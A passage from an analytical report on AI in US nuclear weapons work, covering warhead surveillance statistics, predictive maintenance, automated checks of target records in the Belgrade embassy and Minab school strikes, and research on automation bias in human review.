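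Over four years, the programme carried out only three of 12 planned flight tests of the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Three tests have a 90% chance of finding a defect only if it affects at least 54% of the warheads. Officials told GAO they weren't worried, because they had also tested newly built W88s that had never entered the stockpile. Those tests provide useful evidence about manufacturing, but not about ageing.

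The National Academies have noted that the United States carried out too few nuclear tests to give a statistical basis for confidence, so explosive testing never solved the small-sample problem either. In *Stockpile surveillance*, Johnson, Keller and colleagues list ways of finding faults besides sampling, including research, routine stockpile work and underground tests. They report that problems had turned up in every type of weapon they expected to be in the stockpile in 2000.

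### Reading scans and test results

The Washington Times (2025) reported that David Beck, who runs NNSA's defence programmes, told a congressional committee in written answers that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile. But the newspaper links this use to problems in warhead modernisation, such as discovering new materials, which is different from detecting ageing in old parts.

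Ageing is hard to spot because weapons rarely fail. GAO reported that from 1958 to 1996 the surveillance programme tested about 14,000 weapons and recorded about 2,400 findings. Only 370 of those findings lowered a weapon's reliability or led to some action, and about 1.3% of tests found an outright failure. Sandia Lab News reported that staff examined roughly 100 weapons each year. If each weapon counts as one test, that would produce little more than one failure a year across all nine types. At that rate, it would take decades to collect enough examples to train a supervised classifier.

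Unsupervised methods suit this work better because they can learn from sound parts alone. One method trains a model to redraw a scan as it would look without flaws, then subtracts the redrawn version from the original. Another reduces each patch of the scan to a list of numbers and flags patches whose numbers are far from those of sound parts. Both can misidentify an imaging artefact as a crack. Dense metal, for example, often causes bright and dark streaks in X-ray scans.

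Pantex's *CoLOSSIS Key to Nondestructive Stockpile Analysis* describes a fielded computed tomography system that uses X-ray images to build a three-dimensional picture of a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Each of its four cameras can take an image of 64 million pixels, in which a tired inspector could easily overlook a small flaw.

At least two laboratory projects apply AI to related inspections. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sandia staff have set up a tool that scans ceramic weapon components with ultrasound and uses AI to look for anomalies. The tool is best treated as in development. *Enhancing Nuclear Material Storage Container Surveillance with Automation and Machine Learning Toolkits* (Lee, Lukow and colleagues) describes tools in development at Los Alamos for inspecting nuclear material containers rather than warheads.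 Radiation limits how often people can do these inspections, so automation could make them more frequent as well as more accurate.

No public figures seem to exist for how many real flaws either tool finds or how many sound parts it wrongly flags. Both would affect the sampling calculation. For example, if a program caught 80% of flaws in the parts it examined, the chance of finding a defect that affects 10% of warheads would fall from 90% to 84%. Even a perfect program would leave that chance at 90%, because it can't find a flaw in a warhead that nobody has opened.

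AI would help more if it let engineers examine far more parts without damaging them. With the same program, 287 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding a defect that affects only 1% of parts. If the program also wrongly flagged 2% of sound parts, engineers would have about six false flags and two or three real ones to check. Engineers can scan a flagged part again, so this ratio is less of a problem than it would be in a warning centre. Getting the parts is harder, because withdrawing and dismantling 287 warheads would take far longer than reading the scans. Faster reading is therefore more immediately useful on a production line or in a storage vault, where the parts are already within reach.

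Software can also look for unusual combinations of results in test data. Sandia Lab News reports that eight of the 11 warheads of each type went through more than 400 tests each. A detector could flag a battery that passes every test but takes slightly longer to reach full voltage than others of its age. With so many measurements, though, some will look unusual by chance. If each of 400 independent measurements had a 1% chance of a false flag, sound warheads would average four false flags each, and 98% would have at least one. Engineers would need to set a much higher threshold for flagging each measurement, and the detector would then miss some subtle changes.

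Missing records are another problem, because a model can't compare a part's condition today with its condition when new if nobody can find the original measurement. Sandia Lab News reported in its article on the programme that many designers of early weapons had kept their reasoning in personal notebooks and then retired. Some test records had spent years in boxes in the Manzano Mountains, and one Sandia department was then digitising them.

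### Forecasting with physics

Past defects are a poor guide to when a warhead will wear out. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, an older article on how the laboratories assess warheads, says that defects have historically accumulated at less than 1% per quarter century. A linear extrapolation of that rate gives a lifetime of more than 2,000 years. The article doesn't recommend relying on this estimate, because small changes can build up and cause a sudden failure. A machine-learning model trained on the same history would have the same weakness, however well it fitted the data.

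Physics-based models describe what makes a part change, so they can give forecasts for ages that no warhead has reached. For example, chemists often use the Arrhenius equation to calculate how heat speeds up a reaction:

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the speed of the reaction, T is the temperature in kelvin, E is the energy needed to start the reaction, and A and R are constants. Engineers can heat a rubber seal in an oven and use the equation to work out how many years of normal storage that represents. For example, one year at 60°C matches about 51 years at 20°C if E is 80 kilojoules per mole, but only about 19 years if E is actually 60. The equation also assumes that the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. If damp causes most of the damage in storage, the oven test could miss it.

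Simulations also tend to model the weapon as designed. Fernandez notes that they help with basic understanding but rarely uncover manufacturing defects or unknown failure modes. A simulation can show what a crack of a certain size would do, but finding the crack usually requires opening a warhead.

Detailed simulations are slow, so engineers can train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, on their results and use it instead. If one simulation takes a day, a surrogate might give an approximate answer in a fraction of a second, so engineers could try thousands of combinations of age, temperature and manufacturing variation. The surrogate has all the mistaken assumptions of the original simulation, plus errors of its own. Its own errors are likely to grow under conditions that its training simulations didn't cover.

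A related idea is the digital twin, a computer model of a particular weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, NNSA uses AI to create such twins to study ageing. The memo gives no test results.

Engineers can include a surrogate's errors in the ratio that NNSA uses to judge whether a part is good enough:

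confidence factor = M / U

M is the margin between a part's expected performance and the minimum requirement, and U is the uncertainty in those values. As an illustration, suppose a part must deliver 100 units of output and engineers expect it to deliver 130, with an uncertainty of 10. The ratio M/U is 3. If the part loses half a unit a year, the margin after 20 years is 20 and the ratio is 2. But if those figures come from a surrogate whose errors add an independent uncertainty of 15, the total uncertainty is about 18 (√(10² + 15²)) and the ratio is only 1.1. Leaving out the surrogate's errors would make an ageing part look much safer than it is.

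Measuring those errors requires experiments, which NNSA carries out on materials and on assemblies that produce no nuclear explosion. Many of its science facilities are decades old, according to a 2026 GAO review. Faster models could therefore produce predictions much more quickly than laboratories can check them.

Machine learning can also find patterns that no physical model includes. Hruby and Miller consider it especially useful where nobody can write down the relationship between data and result, but warn that the patterns need not be causal. A model might learn that seals from one depot age faster only because that depot holds the oldest warheads. Its forecasts would be poor as soon as the services moved newer weapons there.

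Forecasts also help officials plan production. Suppose a model predicts that a part will fall below its requirement after 20 years, with a standard deviation of two years. Replacing it after 16 years leaves only about a 2% chance that it fails first. If the factory needs three years' notice, officials have to order in year 13. A forecast with a standard deviation of one year would let them order in year 15 and replace the part in year 18 at the same risk. But if the real standard deviation were still two years, about 16% of parts would fail before they were replaced. These figures are illustrative, but any model based on data from few parts that have reached the end of their lives could overstate its precision in this way.

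### Missiles, bombers and ground equipment

The armed services have more failures to learn from when they maintain the systems that carry nuclear weapons. Suppose a fleet of 70 bombers flies 300 hours per aircraft each year, and one type of pump fails once every 2,000 flight hours. Engineers would record about ten failures of that pump each year, along with the sensor readings before each one. They could train a supervised classifier on some of the failures and test it on the rest.

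Missiles produce less useful data. A silo's electronics run all the time, so they wear out and leave records, but a rocket motor fires only once. A test flight destroys the missile, leaving engineers little hardware to examine, so they rely on data transmitted during the flight, other motors of the same age and physical models of how the propellant changes. Ground equipment such as generators and radios is probably the easiest case, because it fails often enough to study and technicians can usually replace a part without touching a weapon.

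More data hasn't led quickly to better maintenance. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the Pentagon adopted a predictive maintenance policy in 2002, but the services had made little progress until recently. They were running pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Army and Navy officials said predictions may have prevented accidents on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter, but acknowledged that their experience was limited. The services generally had no measures to show whether the approach worked.

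GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine, and six of the seven still open concerned measuring or monitoring results. The Navy, which operates the missile submarines, had carried out all four addressed to it, although some for the Marine Corps remained open. The Air Force, which operates the bombers and the land-based missiles, had named an office to lead the work and written a plan. It had expected to complete its measures for evaluating the results by December 2025 but had not done so.

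GAO looked at ground combat systems, ships, submarines and aircraft, so its findings don't cover missiles in silos. They still suggest that officials should be cautious about claims that maintenance forecasts work for nuclear forces. If a service can't show that forecasts work for ordinary aircraft, it will have a harder time doing so for equipment that fails less often.

Nuclear command equipment may be at an earlier stage. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that AI "could be used" to plan maintenance and upgrades and to avoid unexpected interruptions (proposed). Her wording suggests this is not yet routine, but Mishra and Reiner treat it as established and may know of examples she didn't mention.

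### When the forecast is wrong

A false alarm about a warhead has much worse consequences than one about a pump. Workers have to move and dismantle the weapon, which takes it out of service and may damage it. This work also uses scarce capacity. In 1996 GAO found a backlog of 114 detonator sets awaiting tests, after responsibility for them moved between sites.

If engineers opened fewer randomly chosen warheads to make room for those a model flagged as suspicious, the random sample would also be less likely to reveal a defect. If the model chose half of the 22, the 11 random ones would give only a 69% chance of finding a defect that affects 10% of the type. A good model might more than make up the difference, but with a bad one, engineers would open the wrong warheads and have a smaller random sample with which to discover the model's mistakes. Engineers would do better to inspect suspicious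 warheads in addition to the full random sample.

The harm from a missed defect depends on how many warheads have it. Planners can allow for a 1% failure rate in a warhead type, and Strategic Command already uses NNSA's reliability figures in its planning. A defect in every warhead of a type would be much worse, but engineers should see it in the first one they open if their tests can detect it. The most dangerous defect would be one that affected a whole type and appeared only in a nuclear explosion. Random sampling would not find it, and neither would a scanner trained on parts that engineers had wrongly labelled as sound.

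Such errors are still much less urgent than errors in missile warning. Officials told GAO in 1996 that they could generally suspend tests of several long-lived parts, including pits, for three years before their confidence fell to a worrying level. Officers who receive a false warning of attack have only minutes to assess it. The Federation of American Scientists also considers AI models of warhead ageing less risky than AI in warning or decision support, though it notes that an insecure model could leak technical data about weapons. The main exception is a defect that makes an accident more likely. It threatens the "never" half of the always/never requirement from the day it appears, so engineers can't safely wait for the next annual review.

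Even when decisions are made slowly, errors in a shared forecast can have large consequences. If one surrogate model informed the assessments of several warhead types, an error in it could cause a common-mode failure affecting them all. The laboratories review one another's assessments, but this review helps less if they use the same model or train their models on the same simulations.

False confidence could affect the choice between repairing old warheads and building new ones. Williams (2026), NNSA's administrator, told Congress that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and would focus on weapons production. Its fiscal 2027 budget request would raise production modernisation by 65%, to $8.8 billion, and stockpile management by 9%, to $6.5 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). An agency that needs work for its new factories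 may be less inclined to question a forecast that old parts are failing. But those factories would let it respond faster to a defect that surveillance had missed.

Forecasts could also influence whether the United States resumes explosive testing. The budget request has no line for testing, but members of Congress raised testing policy in hearings on the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* quotes Senator Deb Fischer, chair of the strategic forces subcommittee, as saying that she has "faith" in the laboratories' models but that it is "always good to be ready" to test. An overconfident model could lead officials to dismiss a real problem, while one that exaggerated ageing could strengthen the case for a test, which might prompt other countries to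 test too.

By the sampling formula, a single nuclear test would have only a 10% chance of revealing a defect present in 10% of warheads. It would be more useful for checking a specific prediction about a whole warhead type, such as whether ageing has reduced its yield. Officials would therefore need to know exactly which prediction was in doubt and whether a non-nuclear experiment could check it instead.

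## Cross-checking targeting data by algorithm

A missile flies to the coordinates planners load into it, so a well-maintained warhead can still hit the wrong building if the target record is wrong. Checking software compares each record with other records, satellite images and lists of protected places, and flags contradictions for a person to resolve. Most public evidence about errors in target records comes from conventional bombing, where mistakes are usually discovered soon after the bombs land. A wrong entry in a nuclear plan could go unnoticed for decades because nobody carries out the plan.

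### From database to war plan

In American practice, a target record usually exists long before any war. The pseudonymous blogger dolos outlines the usual sequence in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*. Analysts give a facility an identifying Basic Encyclopedia number and enter the facility in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB, fielded), a worldwide list of potential targets. Planners choose aim points on particular buildings and write them into a contingency plan, which they review at routine conferences and again in each new crisis. One number can cover a whole compound. If one of its buildings becomes a school, an aim point on that building would be badly wrong, even though the entry for the compound may still be broadly right.

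Several organisations help check targeting data. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies target data, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency examines satellite imagery, and officers at the regional command create the coordinates. Those officers are supposed to update older DIA data with newer imagery. Albergotti (2026) reports in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that military lawyers also scrutinise the list, and that reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But target vetting, a formal check of the underlying intelligence, is optional, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

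MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The DIA is developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

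Preplanned nuclear targeting leaves plenty of time for checks. Planners choose targets and weapons in peacetime and combine them into prepared options for the President to choose from, so analysts could spend weeks investigating a doubtful record. Adaptive targeting changes the target list during a crisis. Saltini and colleagues describe a continuous process in which new intelligence updates the database, an analysis program ranks targets by threat, importance and position, and officers approve the changes before anyone acts on them. In their account, the priority list adjusts automatically, so a software check run in the morning might not cover the list that officers approve in the afternoon.

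The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists adaptive planning among the essential functions of NC3, but the use of AI for it is mostly inferred. Saltini and colleagues point to AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and Israel, but they name no nuclear system that ranks targets with AI. There also seems to be no public account of how Strategic Command's planning software checks the records it receives, or how far nuclear planners rely on MIDB. They presumably use some of its data, because an air base has the same coordinates whichever weapon is assigned to it. Still, AI checking of nuclear target records is best treated as a proposal.

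### Five checks and their typical errors

To find out whether two sources agree on a target's identity and location, engineers use record matching. The software compares the records field by field and gives each field that agrees a weight:

w = m / u

Here m is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same site, and u is the chance that it agrees when they describe different sites. Suppose coordinates lie within 50 metres of each other in 95% of true pairs and 0.1% of false ones, which gives a weight of 950 (0.95 / 0.001). If names agree in 80% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, their weight is 80. Agreement on both multiplies the odds of a true match by 76,000. If the names disagree, their weight falls to about 0.2 (0.20 / 0.99), but the combined weight is still about 190, so the software might well link the records anyway.

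If a barracks had become a school, the same place would appear under a new name. A program built to tidy a database might treat the new name as a misspelling, but one built to find errors should flag it. Record matching can also merge the records of two neighbouring sites, such as a clinic and the base next door, or fail to link two records of the same site. Differences in spelling alone make matching harder. After American missiles hit an Iranian school in February 2026, The New York Times spelled its name Shajarah Tayyebeh, Albergotti spelled it Shajareh Tayyebeh, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* spelled it Shajareh Tayyiba.

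A fixed rule can check whether a record is current by flagging any whose last review is older than a set limit. The right limit depends on how often sites of that kind change:

P = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

If the chance that a site's use changes in any one year is 2%, an illustrative figure, the chance that it has changed since the last review is 13% after seven years and 33% after 20. A check on the review date typically goes wrong when an analyst opens a record and saves it without looking at new evidence, because saving moves the date forward and the record passes. It would be safer to check the date of the newest image or report behind the record.

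Change detection compares two images of the same place. In its simplest form, the software lines them up and averages the difference in brightness over all N pixels:

D = Σ |new − old| / N

This simple version can easily miss a school. Suppose a newly painted playground covers 400 of an image's 40,000 pixels and changes the brightness of each by 100 units. D is then only 1. If a lower sun in the second image changes every pixel by 5 units, D is 5 even though nothing on the ground has changed. Comparing small patches helps, because D is 100 in a patch filled by the playground. Models can also be trained to ignore shadows and seasonal changes, but they may learn to ignore a thin new wall too. No version can detect a change in a building's use if the outside looks the same.

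The software looks for protected sites (schools, hospitals, embassies and places of worship) near each aim point. It relies on a "no-strike" list, so it typically errs by missing a site that the list omits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders draw up these lists. Nuclear weapons affect such a large area that a distance rule would flag almost any target near a town. A narrower rule that checked only whether the aim point was on a protected building would be more useful for finding bad records.

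Integrity codes show whether data changed in transfer. The sender's computer calculates a short code from the whole record, and the recipient's computer repeats the calculation and rejects the record if the codes differ. A random change has about one chance in 4.3 billion of getting past a 32-bit code, and a code made with a secret key also detects deliberate changes. This is probably the most reliable of the five checks, but it only shows that the record arrived unchanged, so a record that was wrong before it was sent will still pass.

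False rejections happen when a program converts a record to another format, which legitimately changes the code. Conversion can also cause real errors. For example, rounding a latitude to two decimal places can move an aim point by more than 500 metres. Saltini and colleagues describe a shipboard network that can pass new targeting data to the right system without anyone moving it by hand. This should reduce copying mistakes, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice an odd number.

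### When three sources are really one

Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they obtained their information separately. Suppose that three sources are each wrong about a site 2% of the time. All three are wrong in 8 cases per million (0.02³) if their errors are independent, but in 20,000 per million (2%) if the second and third copied the first. A program that only counted matching records would find three-way agreement in both situations.

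Even if copying happened in only 5% of records, all three sources would be wrong in about 1,000 cases per million (0.05 × 0.02, plus a tiny contribution from the other records), more than 100 times the figure for independent sources. Copying is similar to a common-mode failure in which one cause gives two sensors false readings at once.

Independent errors are easier to catch than copied ones. Three analysts working separately will rarely all mistake a school for a naval depot, so their records will usually conflict and the software can flag them. If the analysts copy the error from one another, their records will agree and the software will find no conflict. To guard against this, the database has to store where each entry came from, and the software has to count original observations, such as a photograph or a visit, instead of records.

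### What a good checker misses

Suppose a database holds 10,000 records, 100 of which contain an error, and the checker finds 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound records.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with an error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound records | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All records | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, mark real errors. The checker missed the other ten errors, which are now among 9,415 records marked as checked, where people are less likely to look for them. It is still useful, since the error rate among the records it passed is about 0.1% instead of 1%. But the database improves only if somebody works through all 585 flags and corrects the 90 bad records.

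Resolving about 580 flags at half an hour each would take about 290 hours, which a small team could manage in a couple of weeks. In a crisis, adaptive targeting might change 200 records in an afternoon. At the same rates, the checker would raise about 12 flags, which would take one analyst six hours to resolve. Leaders facing a missile attack couldn't wait that long, so planners would have to decide in advance whether a flagged target stays in the plan.

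Engineers could reduce the analysts' work by raising the threshold for flagging a record. If the higher threshold flagged only 1% of correct records but 70% of faulty ones, analysts would have only 169 flags to investigate, and 41% of them would be real errors. However, 30 errors would go undetected instead of ten.

A checker finds records that contradict other data, so it is weakest where every source repeats the same mistake, as happened in Belgrade in 1999.

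### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the error to outdated maps and poor tradecraft and writes that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

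George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress that July. Officers had a street address for the arms agency but no map that showed its building, so they estimated its position from building numbers on nearby streets. This method was far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but the databases that the military used to check targets still had its old location. A search for protected sites near the aim point therefore found nothing. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation.

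AI had no part in the bombing, which required errors about the locations of both the arms agency and the embassy. A correct record of the embassy would probably have exposed the mistake about the agency. Comparing the databases would not have helped, because they agreed with one another, but a current list of embassy addresses from outside the military might have helped.

Tenet called database maintenance "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and said it had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. John Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, similarly told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

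### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 175.

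The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separating it from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. Just Security, a legal analysis site, notes that the school had a "years-long online presence".

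An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building later, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database. The building was still labeled as military when the DIA passed its data to Central Command, which ran the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates. Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the DIA, according to The New York Times.

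The officers also relied on imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal. This is hard to reconcile with its report that commercial images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. The military image may have been older or less detailed, or nobody may have recognised what it showed. If it did date from 2019, change detection might have missed the school, because the walls and football field would have appeared in both the old image and a new one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show that walls built in 2022 separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings. Change detection could have picked up those walls, and a closer look at the clinic might have led someone to the school next door.

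Several human checks also failed or never took place. It remains unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting process. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though the mission's report isn't binding, as Hindustan Times notes in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

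The next table shows how the five checks might have performed in each case.

| Check | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record matching | Pass, because the databases shared the same error | Flag, but only with access to the 2019 note |
| Date rule | Possible flag for the old maps | Flag, if it used the date of the evidence |
| Change detection | A new building at most, with no sign of who used it | Flag, if the older image predated the school |
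| Protected-site rule | Pass, because the embassy's listed location was out of date | Flag, but only if someone had listed the school |
| Integrity code | Pass | Pass |

The United States has still not released a full account. President Trump first blamed Iran. When PolitiFact asked for evidence, the White House pointed to his later comments that other countries, including Iran, had Tomahawks. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

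Until then, most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times, Reuters (2026) and CNN each cited their own sources in March when reporting that the data was outdated, but many of those sources seem to have described the same preliminary investigation. Their agreement is good evidence of what the investigators thought, but much weaker evidence that the investigators were right.

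### Whether AI played a part

Early reports mostly did not blame AI. Investigators looked at whether any AI model was at fault, but officials told The New York Times in March that human error was more likely. Albergotti came to the same conclusion a week later. His sources said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, selected in advance from a list built over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

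By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Their criticism concerned the Maven Smart System (fielded), a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan strikes. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

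These accounts are compatible. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that AI was part of a process run by people. The bad record existed before Maven processed it. AI could still have contributed if staff skipped a check because they thought the software had already done it.

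In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, software had already identified the problem that some staff were supposedly counting on Maven to find. The warnings may have come from a different program, or may have covered so many records that nobody paid attention to any one warning. An automated date check would help if there wasn't one already, but if a checker flagged old intelligence and commanders overrode it, the military would need a rule that stops a strike until someone has resolved the flag.

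Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software with current images and public data, but software that used only the official target database would have repeated the mistake. He also reports that reviewers normally send a target for computer-vision analysis only after noticing something odd. At Minab, a reviewer would have had to suspect the error before the software could check for it, so it would be better to run the comparison on every target automatically.

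### Speed in the Iran war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so this average doesn't measure the time spent on each one, but Zee News reports that Maven cut much of the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

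*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used alongside Maven, is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", which could fit either account. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

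Generating more targets in less time produces more errors even if the error rate stays the same. A hypothetical 1% error rate across 13,000 target records would mean 130 bad records, and the checker from the earlier example, which catches 90% of errors, would miss 13 of them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

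AI can also introduce false data. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, but the report was false, and the military had used AI in producing it. If analysts had copied the claim into several databases, record matching would have made it look well supported.

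### Checking nuclear target lists

The tools that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike are the closest thing to a fielded checker of this kind. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they review the underlying intelligence again, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag errors that people may have missed. The tools have reportedly found some anomalies already. No figures seem to have been published on how many errors they miss or how many sound records they wrongly flag, and public accounts don't connect them to nuclear planning.

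Some targeting experts have also proposed automatically comparing targeting data with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. These services are less likely to contain the military's mistakes, and the comparison might have worked at Minab. It could also help check nuclear target lists, but planners could hardly send secret coordinates to a commercial company. They would have to keep a private copy of the public map and update it often, since a copy made before 2013 would have shown no school at Minab.

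## Human review of machine output and automation bias

Warning, maintenance and targeting software usually sends its results to a person, such as an officer who assesses alerts or an analyst who checks flagged target records. Officials often cite this person as the main safeguard. But keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the system can't act without a person's approval, helps only if that person notices the machine's mistakes. People tend to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

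A simple formula shows how much it matters:

L = b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)

L is the share of the machine's errors that get past the reviewer, b is the share of outputs the reviewer accepts without checking, and c is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Suppose c is 90%. A reviewer who accepts 5% of outputs unchecked lets through about 15% of the errors, while one who accepts 60% lets through 64%. More careful checking would hardly help the second reviewer, since raising c to 99% would reduce L to 60%.

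### Two errors and their opposite

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong output. An officer would do this by passing on a false attack warning without looking at the radar data. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer would do this by overlooking a real launch because a classifier had labelled it a fire. Errors of omission are harder to discover because there is no alert to investigate.

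| Machine | Reality | Person goes along with the machine | Person goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Attack | Correct warning | Ignored warning |
| Alert | No attack | Error of commission | False alarm stopped |
| No alert | Attack | Error of omission | Attack caught anyway |
| No alert | No attack | Correct silence | False alarm raised by a person |

The ignored warning in the first row is the opposite fault, and it has at least two causes. One is a long run of false alarms, which Defense Secretary Brown worried about in 1980. Another is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system (fielded) had correctly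 identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Warning officers to be more sceptical of the machine should reduce errors of commission but could lead them to ignore more real alerts. It might not reduce errors of omission, because an officer can distrust a noisy sensor's alerts and still assume that nothing is happening when it gives none.

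### What experiments have found

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999) gave 80 students a simplified flight simulator. The students watched gauges while doing other tasks, and half had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right but sometimes failed. When it missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate.

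People can still do better with an aid than without one, despite these results. If they respond to every event the aid flags and miss 41% of those it doesn't, they will miss fewer events overall than the unaided students did, provided the aid misses less than about 7% of events. A good classifier could easily meet that standard for common events, such as launches of familiar missiles. The comparison is much less reassuring for a nuclear attack, because nobody knows the classifier's miss rate.

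Professionals also show automation bias. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested 25 airline pilots in a 1998 simulator study. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report, and every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine.

Horowitz and Kahn's much larger 2024 survey experiment sampled 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and urban adults in China and Russia. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This comparison let the researchers separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled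 off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore do more harm than good if it makes officers more trusting without teaching them how the system fails.

Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The researchers had thought the cadets might be more biased, because military life rewards speed and officers may lack technical knowledge, or less biased, because West Point teaches cadets about AI and decision-making.

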